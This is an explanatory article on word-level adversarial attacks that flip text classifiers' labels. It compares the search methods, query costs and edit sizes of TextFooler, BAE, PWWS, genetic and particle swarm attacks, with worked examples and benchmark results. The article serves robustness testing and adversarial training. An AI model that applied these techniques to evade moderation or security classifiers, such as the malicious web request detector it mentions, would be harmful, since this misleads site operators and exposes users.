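# Trade-offs between attack strength, edit size and running time in word-level adversarial attacks on text

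## What is a word-level attack, and how are its strength, edit size and cost measured?

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a review, or business, sports, science or world news for a news item. A word-level adversarial attack replaces words in a text until the classifier gives the wrong label, while trying to preserve the meaning for a human reader. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. Websites use text classifiers to moderate content and flag misinformation, so site owners have reason to find out how easily a few changed words can mislead the classifier.

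Changing one word is sometimes enough to change a model's prediction. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced "wonderful" with "extraordinaire" in the movie review "it's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids". Their victim model, a version of the language model BERT trained to tell good reviews from bad ones, switched its label from positive to negative.

Different attacks edit the same text in different ways. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) ran three attacks on the review "skillful as he is, mr. shyamalan is undone by his pretensions". BAE changed "mr" to "love". A2T changed "skillful" to "crafty" and "mr" to "mister". GAversary, the paper's own attack, changed "mr" to "mister" and "undone" to "conquered". BAE changed the fewest words, so it does best on that measure,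 but its edit is the only one that reads as nonsense.

Researchers report how often an attack succeeds, how much of the text it changes, and how many model queries and seconds it takes. These measures tend to trade off against each other, because an attack that can change more words, or has time to try more candidates, is more likely to find an edit that works.

### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (2020) introduced an open-source Python library that builds every text attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a source of replacement words (called a "transformation" in the library), a set of constraints and a search method. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) organised their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, around the same parts, on the grounds that many published attacks differ in only one of them.

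An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. The two goals are the same only when there are two labels. With four news categories, for example, Liu and colleagues' attack moved an item about unskilled jobs from business to science and technology, but an untargeted attack would also have succeeded by moving it to sports.

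Replacement words mostly come from one of three sources. A synonym list such as WordNet, a lexical database of English, is simple, but it doesn't show which sense of a word the text uses. The second source is a word embedding, which represents each word as a point in space, with words from similar contexts close together. The attack picks replacements from the original word's nearest neighbours. Plain embeddings also put antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" near each other, so many attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push other related words apart. The third source is a language model, which fills the gap after the attack hides the word. Its suggestions fit the surrounding sentence but may not mean the same thing as the original. BAE works this way, and in another of Singh and colleagues' examples it changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking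 to "a short" one.

Constraints are rules that reject some of these replacements. Common ones require the same part of speech, a minimum similarity between the old and new sentence, or a cap on the share of changed words. Others forbid changing a word twice or changing stop words such as "the" and "to". Loosening the constraints makes an attack succeed more often but makes its output worse.

The replacement words and the constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of altered texts the attack may try. Before any constraint applies, a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible replacements for each word has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). With ten replacements per word, the eight-word review above has 214,358,880 altered versions, which is too many to try, and an ordinary review is longer.

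The search method decides which words to change, in what order, and what to replace them with. Most methods compute a score, typically one minus the probability that the victim model gives to the correct label, and prefer edits that raise it. Many use word importance ranking, in which they order the words once by their effect on the prediction and then replace them in that order.

TextAttack's documentation breaks published attacks down along these lines. The four below all have an untargeted goal.

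| Attack | Replacement words | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted word embedding | embedding distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | word importance ranking |
| BAE | BERT's predictions for a hidden word | sentence similarity | word importance ranking |
| Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack | counter-fitted word embedding | share of words changed, language-model perplexity, embedding distance | genetic algorithm |
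| Zang and colleagues' particle swarm attack | HowNet, a knowledge base of word meanings | none listed | particle swarm optimisation |

No two rows differ only in the search method. If the particle swarm attack beats TextFooler, the reason may be its better search or its looser rules, so the documentation advises against comparing these ready-made attacks directly.

### What the attacker can see

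How well an attacker can guide the search depends on what information they can get from the victim model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to each word's numerical representation would affect the model's error. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every word in the text by this estimated effect.

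With score-based access, which many papers call "soft-label", the attacker sees only the probability the victim model assigns to each class. The attacker has to find out how important each word is by experiment, for instance by deleting words one at a time and submitting each resulting text to the model for a prediction. Each submission is one query, so this method takes 20 queries for a 20-word review before the first replacement.

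With label-only ("hard-label") access, an attacker sees just the predicted label. If a replacement lowers the model's confidence in "positive" from 98% to 71%, a score-based attacker knows that the edit helped, but a label-only attacker sees "positive" both times and learns almost nothing. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, consider label-only access the more realistic setting because most commercial services return no confidence scores.

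An attacker can also do most of the search on a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and attacks in place of the victim model, hoping that the same edit fools both. Liu and colleagues searched on four surrogates at once and then submitted at most ten finished candidates to the victim model. They allowed 100 queries per text for the rival attacks that search by querying the victim model.

Query counts are not directly comparable between attacks that use the model's gradients and attacks that have to work without them. In *WADBERT* (2026), a study of a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests, a white-box attack needed only 6.93 queries on average on one dataset, but it also used gradients.

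### Success rate and accuracy under attack

The measures are easiest to follow on a case small enough to check by hand. The five reviews here are invented.

| Review | Words | Label correct before the attack? | Outcome | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | yes | label flipped | 1 | 20 |
| B | 20 | yes | label flipped | 3 | 45 |
| C | 10 | yes | label flipped | 2 | 25 |
| D | 12 | yes | attack failed | – | 60 |
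| E | 15 | no | no attack needed | – | 0 |

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version that the victim model gets wrong:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{texts classified correctly before the attack}} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

The calculation excludes Review E because the model had mislabelled it before the attack. Counting it as a success would credit the attack with the model's own mistake.

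Accuracy under attack is the victim model's accuracy after the attack has run on the test texts, and here E does count:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{\text{texts still classified correctly}}{\text{all test texts}} = \frac{1}{5} = 20\%$$

Lower accuracy under attack means a stronger attack. Accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate, so if the original accuracy is known, the success rate can be calculated from accuracy under attack, and vice versa. With an original accuracy of 80% and a success rate of 75%, accuracy under attack is 80% × 25% = 20%.

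A real run described in the TextAttack library's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* has the same structure, though the attack alters characters instead of whole words. It was run against a classifier on 200 movie reviews, 43 of which the classifier mislabelled before the attack. The attack flipped 128 of the remaining 157, for a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still labelled the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

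Success rate and accuracy under attack can rank models differently. Liu and colleagues ran HQA-Attack, a label-only method, on short movie reviews. It succeeded on 70.6% of texts against a convolutional network (TextCNN) and 67.5% against a recurrent one (LSTM), so TextCNN looks weaker by success rate. But TextCNN started with 94.6% accuracy and the LSTM with 83.6%. Combining these figures with the success rates gives accuracy under attack of about 28% for TextCNN and 27% for the LSTM, making the LSTM very slightly weaker by that measure. Success rate describes the attack better, but a model's owner can use accuracy under attack to see how much accuracy remains.

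Both measures assume that the altered text still deserves its old label. If a replacement turns a good review into a lukewarm one, the classifier may be right to change its prediction, but the formula still counts this as a success. The set of texts can also shrink for other reasons. For example, the evaluation in *PivotAttack* (2026) leaves out texts that large language models refuse to answer when they are the victim models.

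### Modification rate and sentence similarity

Modification rate, which many papers call perturbation rate, is the percentage of a text's words that the attack changed. For an original text $x$ of $n$ words and an altered version $x'$,

$$\text{modification rate} = 100 \times \frac{H(x, x')}{n}$$

where $H$, the Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which the two texts have different words. Reviews A, B and C come out at 12.5%, 15% and 20%, with a mean of 15.8%. Review D contributes nothing, since a failed attack leaves no adversarial text to measure. An attack that succeeds only on easy texts can therefore show a flatteringly low rate.

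The percentage of words changed also depends on the length of the text. Guo and colleagues used two sets of movie reviews, one averaging 20 words and the other 215. Swapping one word changes 5% of an average review in the first set and less than 0.5% in the second.

Since one swap can be harmless or ruinous, papers usually add a measure of sentence similarity. A sentence encoder, most often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

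$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If an encoder represented the original text as $u = (3, 4)$ and the altered version as $v = (4, 3)$, their cosine similarity would be $24 / (5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Identical texts score 1. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers per text, not two.

A high similarity score is only limited evidence that an attack has preserved a text's meaning. *OASIS* (2026), a label-only attack, is evaluated with the same similarity module that it uses as a constraint. If an attack discards every candidate that scores below a threshold on an encoder, its average score on that encoder cannot fall below the threshold, however the texts read. Roth and colleagues judged in 2021 that automatic similarity measures were not yet close to human judgement. The problem is clearer for web requests, the setting of *WADBERT*. TextFooler changed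 just 2% of the words in one dataset there, but neither that figure nor a high similarity score can guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still malicious.

Some papers also measure fluency. Guo and colleagues count new grammatical errors and compute perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model.

### Queries and running time

The mean number of queries depends on which of the five reviews are counted. Over the three successes it is (20 + 45 + 25) / 3 = 30. Over all four attacked reviews it is 150 / 4 = 37.5, because the failed attack on D took the most queries. Yoo and colleagues report the mean per successful attack, but papers do not always make clear which mean they use. The TextAttack page gives 32.7 queries as the average "among the 157 successful attacks", but 157 is the number of attempts and only 128 succeeded, so the average could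 belong to either group.

Many experiments also set a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per attacked text. Guo and colleagues based their budgets on the average number of queries TextFooler used. It used about 110 on the short reviews, so they set budgets of 50, 100 and 150. It used 733 on the long reviews, so they set budgets of 400, 700 and 1,000. They counted every query toward the budget, including those that a label-only attack uses to find its first wrong answer.

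Running time is the number of seconds an attack takes on stated hardware. Yoo and colleagues used the number of queries as a stand-in because it doesn't depend on the computer. Singh and colleagues timed their attacks on a machine with a GeForce RTX 2080 graphics card and reported queries separately. Query counts can leave out much of the running time. If the attack on the invented reviews took 6 seconds and the victim model answered each query in 10 milliseconds, the 150 queries would account for only 1.5 seconds. The rest would go to finding replacements and checking constraints, which takes longer when a language model has to propose the words.

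### Who needs which measure

Someone testing a model's robustness mostly wants a strong attack, because one that misses weaknesses makes the model look more robust than it is. The model's owner can also query it freely and has its gradients. Singh and colleagues recommend their own attack, which changes more words than its rivals, for offline security tests in fields such as finance, law and medicine, even where the altered texts are unrealistic. This is reasonable for finding the worst case, but a tester who wants to know what real users or attackers will write also has to consider the edits.

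Adversarial training, which adds adversarial texts to a model's training data so that the model learns to resist them, needs many examples quickly. The news dataset that Singh and colleagues used has 120,000 training texts. Attacking each of them once takes about 33 hours at one second per text, and nearly two weeks at ten seconds. Yoo and colleagues therefore accept that a faster search may be preferable for adversarial training even if it succeeds less often.

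An outside attacker cares about the number of queries because services charge for them and limit them, and a stream of near-identical texts can expose the attacker. When Liu and colleagues attacked the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud, query limits led them to test fewer rival methods, on just 100 reviews. Edit size also matters to this attacker if a person will read the result.

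### Dominated attacks and the Pareto front

Because attacks are judged on several measures and used for several purposes, there may be no single best one. We can still rule out any attack that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here are three invented attacks, run on the same texts against the same victim model.

| Invented attack | Attack success rate | Modification rate | Running time per text |
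|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 16% | 4 s |
| Q | 75% | 10% | 2 s |
| R | 70% | 12% | 3 s |

Q dominates R because it succeeds more often, changes fewer words and finishes sooner, so nobody who cares only about these three measures has a reason to use R. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because P is stronger while Q is faster and makes smaller edits. The Pareto front is the set of attacks that no other attack dominates, in this case P and Q. The choice between them depends on how much larger an edit and how much more running time the user will accept for P's extra strength.

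Whether an attack is on the front depends on the measures used and the attacks being compared. If R took one second instead of three, it would join the front as the fastest of the three attacks, even with the same success rate and edit size.

Some methods in real comparisons are dominated. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on short movie reviews with WordNet synonyms, a genetic algorithm succeeded on 65.6% of texts and used 1,063 queries per success. Beam search, which extends the eight most promising edits at each step, succeeded on 65.8% and used 303 queries per success. The genetic algorithm is therefore dominated on these two measures, although its success rate is only 0.2 percentage points lower.

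## How do the main attacks search for words to change, and how many queries does that take?

A 20-word review with ten permitted replacements for each word has $11^{20} - 1$ altered versions, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. At 10 milliseconds per query, testing them all would take roughly 200 billion years. There is probably no fast method that always finds the best edit. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast solution to every case would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof uses a toy classifier in which each word carries a number, a replacement turns that number into zero, and the score depends on how close the sum of the remaining numbers is to a target. Finding the best edit then means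 finding which numbers add up to the target, which is the subset sum problem, a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

Practical attacks therefore test a tiny part of the search space and may miss an edit that would have worked. To compare their query counts, suppose an attacker has score-based access to a two-class sentiment model and wants to change its prediction for a review of $W = 20$ words. Each word has $T = 10$ replacements that pass the constraints, and the attack succeeds when it changes a second word. The counts below leave out the one query for the original review.

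### Greedy search

Greedy search finds the best single replacement, keeps it, and then looks for the next one. It first tests all ten replacements for each of the 20 words, which takes 200 queries. If none of these texts flips the label, the attack keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then tests all ten replacements for each of the other 19 words, which takes another 190 queries, for a total of 390.

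Greedy search tests about 2% of the 19,200 texts with one or two changed words. Every pair of replacements it tests includes its first choice.

Changing $k$ words in a text of $W$ words takes $T \times (W + (W-1) + \dots + (W-k+1))$ queries, where $T$ is the number of replacements tried for each word. Since $k$ can be as large as $W$, Yoo and colleagues give the growth as $W^2 \cdot T$. If an attack has to change a tenth of the words and $T = 10$, a 20-word review needs two changes and 390 queries. A 200-word review needs 20 changes and 38,100 queries, which is nearly a hundred times as many for a text ten times as long.

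### Beam search

Beam search works like greedy search but keeps $b$ partial edits at each step instead of one, where $b$ is the beam width.

Beam search keeps several partial edits at each step, so it can succeed with fewer changed words than greedy search, which keeps only the best one. Suppose a model labels the invented review "a warm, funny and honest film" positive with probability 0.90. The best single replacement, "comical" for "funny", lowers the probability to 0.70, and the next best, "heated" for "warm", lowers it to 0.72. After "comical", no second replacement gets the probability below 0.55. After "heated", replacing "honest" with "blunt" lowers it to 0.45 and flips the label. Greedy search discards "heated" after the first step, so it needs at least three changed words. With a beam width of two, the attack keeps both partial edits and succeeds with two changed words.

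In the 20-word example, a beam of width 4 uses 200 queries at the first step and up to 4 × 190 = 760 at the second, or up to 960 in total. The total can be lower because different partial edits sometimes lead to the same text. For example, "heated" then "blunt" gives the same review as "blunt" then "heated". The number of queries grows as $b \cdot W^2 \cdot T$.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) extends an earlier attack, BeamAttack. The extended attack combines beam search with a ranking of the words, and it can delete words as well as replace them. It searches until it has found a set number of successful texts, so the attacker can choose among them.

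### Word importance ranking

The best-known attacks rank the words once, on the original text, and then test replacements for one word at a time in that order. In the example, ranking takes 20 queries and the two replaced words take 10 each, for a total of about 40. Even if the attack has to change all 20 words, it needs only 20 + 200 = 220 queries, so the worst case grows as $W \cdot T$. The 200-word review with 20 changes takes 400 queries instead of 38,100. Many papers also call this method "greedy" because it keeps the best replacement at each step, so it is worth checking which of the two methods a paper means.

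TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), ranks by deletion. Each word's score is the resulting fall in the correct label's probability:

$$I_w = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_y$ is the probability of the correct label $y$, and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. If the deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability, which moves such words towards the front of the list. It then drops stop words. (Since it scores them first, it spends queries on words that it won't change.)

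For each remaining word in order, TextFooler gathers up to 50 synonyms, removes those that fail its constraints, and queries the model with the rest. If any replacements flip the label, it picks the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most and goes on to the next word. Jin and colleagues found that the number of queries grew almost linearly with text length, at two to eight per word.

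The order in which an attack tries words matters most when it can change only a few. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead of by ranking, and kept the share of changed words the same, the attack lost most of its strength. BERT's accuracy under attack on short movie reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%.

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also ranks words by deletion and prefers the most similar of several successful replacements. Some versions insert new words next to the old ones, which gives the search more candidates at each position. BERT-Attack (Li et al., 2020) ranks words by replacing each one with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it. To keep edits small, it can change only words in a set top percentage of the ranking. It also stops at the first replacement that flips the label. In the example, this would bring the total to between 31 and 40 queries, but the attack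 may miss a successful text that is more similar to the original.

Another common variant replaces each word in turn with the unknown-word token. This keeps the sentence the same length and, like deletion, takes one query per word.

### Why a single ranking can change too many words

Deleting a word can change the prediction a lot even when no replacement for it does any damage. Here are invented scores for the review "a moving film with a superb cast", which the model labels positive with probability 0.90.

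| Word | Probability of "positive" after deleting it | Importance | Best replacement | Probability of "positive" after replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.60 | 0.30 | splendid | 0.80 |
| moving | 0.75 | 0.15 | affecting | 0.45 |
| cast | 0.85 | 0.05 | troupe | 0.82 |

An attack that ranks by deletion starts with "superb". Its synonyms are also words of praise, so the best of them, "splendid", only lowers the probability to 0.80. The attack keeps "splendid" and then replaces "moving" with "affecting", which flips the label. This changes two of the seven words, a modification rate of 29%. Greedy search tests all the replacements at the start, finds that "affecting" is enough by itself, and changes one word, or 14%.

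The ranking can also go out of date. After the first replacement, the model may depend more on a different word, but an attack that ranks the words only once keeps the old order.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that corrects the mismatch between the effect of deleting a word and the effect of replacing it. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, PWWS multiplies two numbers for each word: the change in score when the unknown-word token replaces it, and the largest gain from any of its replacements. If the unknown-word token has the same effect as deletion in the table, "superb" scores 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 and "moving" scores 0.15 × 0.45, or about 0.07, so PWWS starts with "moving" and changes only one word.

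To calculate these scores, PWWS has to test every replacement for every word before it changes anything. In the 20-word example this takes 20 + 200 = 220 queries, and the second changed word can take up to ten more because the attack has to test its replacements again in the altered text. The number of queries still grows as $W \cdot T$, but PWWS uses nearly all of them on every text, even an easy one. If changing one word is enough, greedy search needs only 200 queries, fewer than PWWS. PWWS also used more queries than greedy search in 8 of Yoo and colleagues' 15 experiments.

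### Ranking by gradient

An attacker with white-box access can skip the 20 ranking queries and use the model's gradients instead. A2T, from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), orders the words using the gradient of the model's loss (its error on the correct label) with respect to each word's embedding. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over them. In the example, this leaves only the 20 queries for the replacements. In the same paper, TextFooler ran about twice as fast with gradient ranking as with deletion.

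Attacks often rank words by the length of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each word but doesn't show whether a particular synonym will change the loss in the direction the attacker wants. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the new word's embedding and the old one's is better, because it estimates the effect of each replacement without a query. Roth and colleagues point out that gradient methods rely on the loss being nearly linear around the original text and on the other words staying fixed. They think neither assumption usually holds, although the search generally succeeds anyway. To guard against bad estimates, some attacks use the gradient only to make a shortlist, which they then check with real queries.

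### The genetic algorithm

All of these methods extend a small number of partial edits one word at a time. Evolutionary methods keep a population of altered texts, change them partly at random and combine the best ones. This lets them reach combinations of word changes that a step-by-step search would discard early, but they need many more queries.

Alzantot and colleagues' attack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), uses a genetic algorithm. *TextAttack* lists its settings as a population of 60, at most 20 generations, eight candidates per word, and changes to no more than 20% of the words. It goes through these steps:

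1. Make 60 copies of the text. In each, pick a word at random, test all its replacements and keep the best.
2. Score every copy. If the best one flips the label, stop.
3. Otherwise carry the best copy over unchanged to the next generation.
4. Fill the other 59 places with "children". For each child, draw two parents, favouring those with high scores, and take each word at random from one parent or the other.
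5. Pick one word in each child at random, test its replacements and keep the best. Then go back to step 2.

Two parents with one changed word each can produce a child with both changes, so the attack may find a good pair of changes without searching through pairs.

In the example, with ten replacements per word, each generation tests about 60 × 10 = 600 texts. A two-word edit can first appear in the generation after the starting one, which brings the total to about 1,200 queries, and a run through all 20 generations takes about 12,000. Yoo and colleagues say the number of queries grows as $g \cdot p \cdot T$, where $g$ is the number of generations and $p$ is the population size. The formula doesn't include text length, although a longer text may need more generations. The 20-word review has only 200 one-word edits, so at least 400 of the 600 tests in the starting population are duplicates,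 which a program can skip if it stores earlier answers.

### Particle swarm optimisation

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapts a search method that imitates a flock of birds. Each "particle" is one altered text. The method records the best text each particle has been so far and the best text that any particle has found. The attack uses 60 particles and at most 20 iterations.

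The attack starts each particle as the original text with one randomly chosen word replaced. At each iteration it scores all the particles and stops if one gets the target label. If not, each particle may copy words first from its own best text and then from the swarm's best text. Over the run, the probability of moving towards its own best text falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore widely at first and gather around the swarm's best text later.

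When a particle moves, a "velocity" $v$ for each word sets the chance of copying that word, through the function $1/(1+e^{-v})$. The update rule for the velocity is

$$v \leftarrow \omega v + (1-\omega)\,[\,I(p, x) + I(g, x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the particle's current word, $p$ is the word in the particle's own best text and $g$ is the word in the swarm's best text. $I$ is 1 if the two words match and −1 if they differ, and $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run. The sign in the printed formula looks like a mistake, because it makes copying more likely when the words match, where copying changes nothing. With $\omega = 0.8$ and a velocity of zero, a word that differs from both best texts has a 40% chance of copying, and a word that matches both has a 60% chance.

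Finally, each particle may mutate by replacing one more word. The chance of mutation is 100% for an unaltered text, 80% when a tenth of the words have changed, and zero once half have changed, which limits the number of edits.

The number of queries depends on how the mutation works. If it picks a replacement at random, each particle needs one query per iteration, so the attack uses at most population times iterations, or 60 × 20 = 1,200 queries. Yoo and colleagues' version generates every one-word change to each particle before picking one, so they say the number of queries grows as $g \cdot p \cdot W \cdot T$. In the example this allows up to 240,000 queries. Actual runs use far fewer because they stop at the first success. Against BERT on short movie reviews, the attack averaged between 2,000 and 2,500 queries per success.

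| Search method | Attack that uses it | Growth in queries | Queries in the example ($W = 20$, $T = 10$, two words changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by gradient | A2T | $W \cdot T$ | 20, plus one gradient |
| Ranking by deletion or masking | TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack | $W \cdot T$ | about 40 |
| Ranking by weighted score | PWWS | $W \cdot T$ | 220 to 230 |
| Greedy search | Lei and colleagues' baseline | $W^2 \cdot T$ | 390 |
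| Beam search, width 4 | BeamAttack (with a ranking) | $b \cdot W^2 \cdot T$ | up to 960 |
| Genetic algorithm | Alzantot and colleagues' | $g \cdot p \cdot T$ | about 1,200 to 12,000 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | Zang and colleagues' | $g \cdot p \cdot W \cdot T$ | up to 240,000 |

### When does greedy search have a guarantee?

Greedy search can miss the best edit, but under one condition it can't miss by much. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score that the attacker can get for the target label by changing only words in the set $S$. Adding a word to $S$ never lowers $f$, since the attacker can always leave that word alone. The condition is that $f$ is also submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. For any set $X$ inside a larger set $Y$, and any word $w$ outside both,

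$$f(X \cup \{w\}) - f(X) \;\geq\; f(Y \cup \{w\}) - f(Y)$$

The more words the attacker has already changed, the less changing another adds to the score. Lei and colleagues used a classical result about functions with this property to show that, with a limit of $m$ changed words, greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score within that limit.

The review of the "warm, funny and honest film" breaks the condition. "Heated" for "warm" was the second-best single replacement and gained 0.18, so "blunt" for "honest" can have gained at most 0.18 by itself. After "heated", "blunt" gained 0.27. The two replacements gain more together than the sum of their separate gains, and greedy search is poor at finding such pairs.

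Even where the guarantee holds, the attack can fail. Suppose the original text scores close to zero on the target label and the best five-word edit would score 0.70. The guaranteed score is then about 0.44, which isn't enough to flip a two-class model. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that rank the words only once. Strictly, it doesn't cover ordinary greedy search either, because $f(S)$ is the best score over all combinations of replacements in $S$. An exact greedy step would reconsider the replacements already in place, whereas the attacks above keep them.

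Lei and colleagues proved that $f$ is submodular for two simplified kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network, in which many filters each scan the text in short windows of words and report their strongest response. Diminishing returns come from taking the maximum. If a filter's strongest response so far is 2, a replacement with a response of 5 adds 3. If an earlier replacement has already raised the maximum to 4, the same replacement adds only 1. The theorem requires that

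- the windows don't overlap;
- the output weights are never negative;
- every permitted replacement raises (or at least doesn't lower) the response of every filter;
- the network has no dropout, which switches units off at random, and no softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

The second is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and updates a memory as it goes. Here the memory must be a single number, the weights must be positive, and the activation function must be concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly. One more word then moves the output less when earlier words have already raised it.

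Working classifiers are far from meeting these conditions. The convolutional network that Jin and colleagues attacked has 300 filters, and a synonym is very unlikely to raise the response of all of them at once. Trained networks normally have both positive and negative weights, and the usual activation functions, ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, aren't concave over their whole range. The theorems also don't cover the models Lei and colleagues tested, because their recurrent network had a memory of 512 numbers and their convolutional one used 5% dropout while making predictions. They suspected that this dropout noise hid the small effect of changing one word at a time. Their attack instead uses the gradient to choose up to five words and tests combinations of replacements, so it can also find changes that work only together.

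Leaving out the softmax also matters, because a guarantee about raw scores doesn't carry over to probabilities. Suppose that two replacements each raise the target label's raw score by 2, from −4 to −2 and then to 0. In a two-class model where the other label's score stays at 0, the target label's probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.50, so the second replacement gains almost four times as much as the first. Greedy search makes the same choices with raw scores or probabilities, because the probability rises whenever the raw score does.

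Neither theorem covers transformers such as BERT, in which every word can affect how the model processes every other. Yoo and colleagues suggested from their results that the problem may be approximately submodular for these models, which would explain why a simple search often does well on them. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives a counterexample to exact submodularity from a BERT model trained on IMDB movie reviews.

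## Which search method does best when all of them choose from the same replacement words?

A fair comparison of search methods has them all search the same set of altered texts, but many comparisons before 2020 didn't do this. TextFooler's paper, for example, compared it with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, although TextFooler filters its edits with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack uses a language model. Another paper reported that its random-sampling attack beat the genetic attack, but that paper left out the constraints that protect the text's meaning.

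In 2020, Yoo and colleagues ran a benchmark that fixed the search space and changed only the search method. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews of businesses, on the short movie reviews, and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 movie reviews. The Yelp reviews are much longer than the other texts. Each method ran in three search spaces:

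- neighbours in a counter-fitted version of GloVe, a widely used word embedding, with a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 between the old and new text (BERTScore compares two texts by matching up BERT's representations of their words);
- HowNet replacements, with the same BERTScore threshold;
- WordNet replacements, with a similarity of at least 0.9 on the Universal Sentence Encoder.

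In all three search spaces, a replacement had to keep the original word's part of speech, no word could change twice, and stop words could not change. The original genetic and particle swarm attacks can combine two permitted texts into one that breaks the constraints, so Yoo and colleagues added a check to prevent this. They report 15 experiments, which attack BERT on all three datasets and the LSTM on Yelp and the movie reviews, in each of the three search spaces.

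### Long reviews

These results are for BERT on Yelp with GloVe replacements. "Random order" goes through the words in random order but tests every replacement for each word and keeps the best.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Queries per success | Modification rate | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% | 55 | 6.16% | – |
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.18% | ranking by gradient |
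| Ranking by unknown-word token | 33.2% | 187 | 6.48% | ranking by gradient |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 6.85% | – |
| Ranking by weighted score (PWWS) | 35.3% | 259 | 4.36% | – |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 810 | 3.41% | – |
| Beam search, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 3.26% | – |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.06% | greedy search; beam search, width 4 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.20% | – |
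| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.61% | – |

Greedy search succeeds more often than the genetic algorithm, uses less than a sixth of the queries and changes a third fewer words. At least one other method dominates the genetic algorithm in 14 of the 15 experiments. The exception is the LSTM on movie reviews with GloVe replacements, where the genetic algorithm succeeded on 39.0% of texts and beam search of width 8 on 38.6%, a difference of two reviews out of 500.

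Ranking by gradient dominates random order and ranking by the unknown-word token. It doesn't dominate ranking by deletion, but only because deletion flipped about five more texts in 1,000. Ranking by gradient needs white-box access, so an attacker who sees only probabilities can't use it, and the two methods it dominated become worth considering again. Random order then uses the fewest queries, and the unknown-word token uses two fewer queries than deletion and changes slightly fewer words. This attacker can rule out only the genetic algorithm.

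Moving from deletion ranking to greedy search takes 621 more queries per successful attack, raises the success rate by 5.8 percentage points and halves the share of changed words. Moving from greedy search to a beam of width 8 takes another 4,736 queries, adds 3.2 points and hardly changes the edit size. Moving from that beam to particle swarm takes 14,733 more queries, adds 4.5 points and doubles the share of changed words. Greedy search seems to offer the best trade-off here, at about 107 extra queries per point gained, compared with roughly 1,500 for the wide beam and 3,300 for the swarm.

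The number of extra queries needed to raise the success rate depends on the replacement words. With HowNet, deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of the Yelp reviews with 364 queries, while greedy search needed 3,668 queries to reach 93.2%. Ten times the queries for 1.3 points is a much worse trade-off. PWWS did better than greedy search, reaching 95.1% with 1,300 queries, although it changed slightly more words (3.11% against 2.52%).

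### Why beam search makes the smallest edits and particle swarm succeeds most often

In a 150-word review, a modification rate of 3.20% means changing about five words, and 6.61% means about ten. Beam search tests every permitted replacement before each change and stops as soon as one of its texts flips the label. It therefore makes few unhelpful changes, and a wider beam has more chances to flip the label one change earlier.

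Particle swarm search adds its changes partly at random, so some of them do nothing, and it stops at its first success without trying to undo the useless ones. The same randomness probably explains its higher success rate, since it can reach combinations of changes that beam search discards early.

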